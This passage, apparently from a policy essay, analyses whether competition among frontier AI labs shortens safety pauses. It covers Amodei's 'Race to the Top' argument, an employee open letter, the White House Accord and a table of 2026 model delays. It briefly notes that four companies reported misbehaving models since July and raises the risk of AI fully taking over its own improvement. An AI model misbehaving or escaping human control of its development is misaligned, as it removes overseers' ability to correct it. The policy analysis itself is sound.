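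In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published with the November announcement, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He does want to go more slowly, and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

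Amodei also explains why a safety-minded lab might want to stay in front. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a lab adopts a safety practice and wins staff or customers because of it, which pushes other labs to copy it. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic could therefore race on capabilities to protect its influence over safety as well as its profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

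Mowshowitz objects that a company can also raise standards from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks the effect is weaker. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from fear of rivals and how much from wanting the benefits of AI soon.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter that autumn, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would affect the pace of progress in ways that are hard to predict. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that they ask the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control how fast frontier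 AI advances. Because the letter asks for the means to slow down together, a lab can endorse it without falling behind a rival.

OpenAI took a similar position when Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until independently approved safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

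### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (signing as xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it has four layers of safety controls and audits but no penalties for a company that breaks its commitments. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the layers include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the Accord also encourages steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

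The Accord sets no limit on how fast a company does research or how often it releases models, and no minimum time for testing. It could still slow a company down if an auditor's objections persuaded it to hold a model back. But a company that feared being overtaken could legally ignore those objections.

Some later plans deal with speed more directly. In a roadmap published on 19 October, Anthropic said that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with measures on the pace of research. It plans to publish a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

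### Two readings of the pauses

On a hopeful reading, the pauses show that a threatened leader can slow down. Anthropic delayed its next model even though OpenAI was close behind and no rule required the delay. OpenAI, which was behind, abandoned a flagship model in the week after its main rival launched a new one. If the threat of being overtaken always outweighed safety, neither company would have done this.

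On a sceptical reading, labs slow down only after an incident, only briefly, and only when their rivals are slowing down too. The record supports some of this:

| Pause | After an incident? | Length | Main rival also slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Yes | Two weeks or more | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | Yes | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Yes | No end date set | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No, but it did badly in internal tests | Up to about seven weeks until its replacement | No |
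| Anthropic, November | No single incident | Six weeks for training, possibly longer | Not clearly |

The claim about incidents fits the first three pauses but only loosely fits the November delay, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. Still, four companies had reported misbehaving models since July, so he had some warning before the delay.

The claim about rivals is the weakest, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, kept releasing models while OpenAI was holding back. In late September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic use its advantage to withhold new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its best models or another lab caught up. He did not ask for a public promise, because an agreement between competitors could cause legal trouble. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before OpenAI had a new Astra model on sale. Anthropic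 had more room to wait than OpenAI, but did not start holding back until three weeks later.

The sceptics' strongest point is that the pauses were short. Every pause with a known length lasted only weeks. In Gan's model, a common rule would add 51 months to the most dangerous period of AI development, and six weeks is less than 3% of that. The figure depends on his assumptions, but it shows that these pauses were far shorter than a slowdown that would greatly change the risk.

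A short pause is also consistent with competition having a strong effect. If Anthropic would have waited six months without a challenger, the threat of entry cut its delay by more than three-quarters. The January review could give some indication of this. If a rival releases a much better model before then and Anthropic resumes training with its safety work unfinished, the threat will probably have shortened the pause. If Anthropic extends the delay despite losing customers, the extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than anything it did in 2026.
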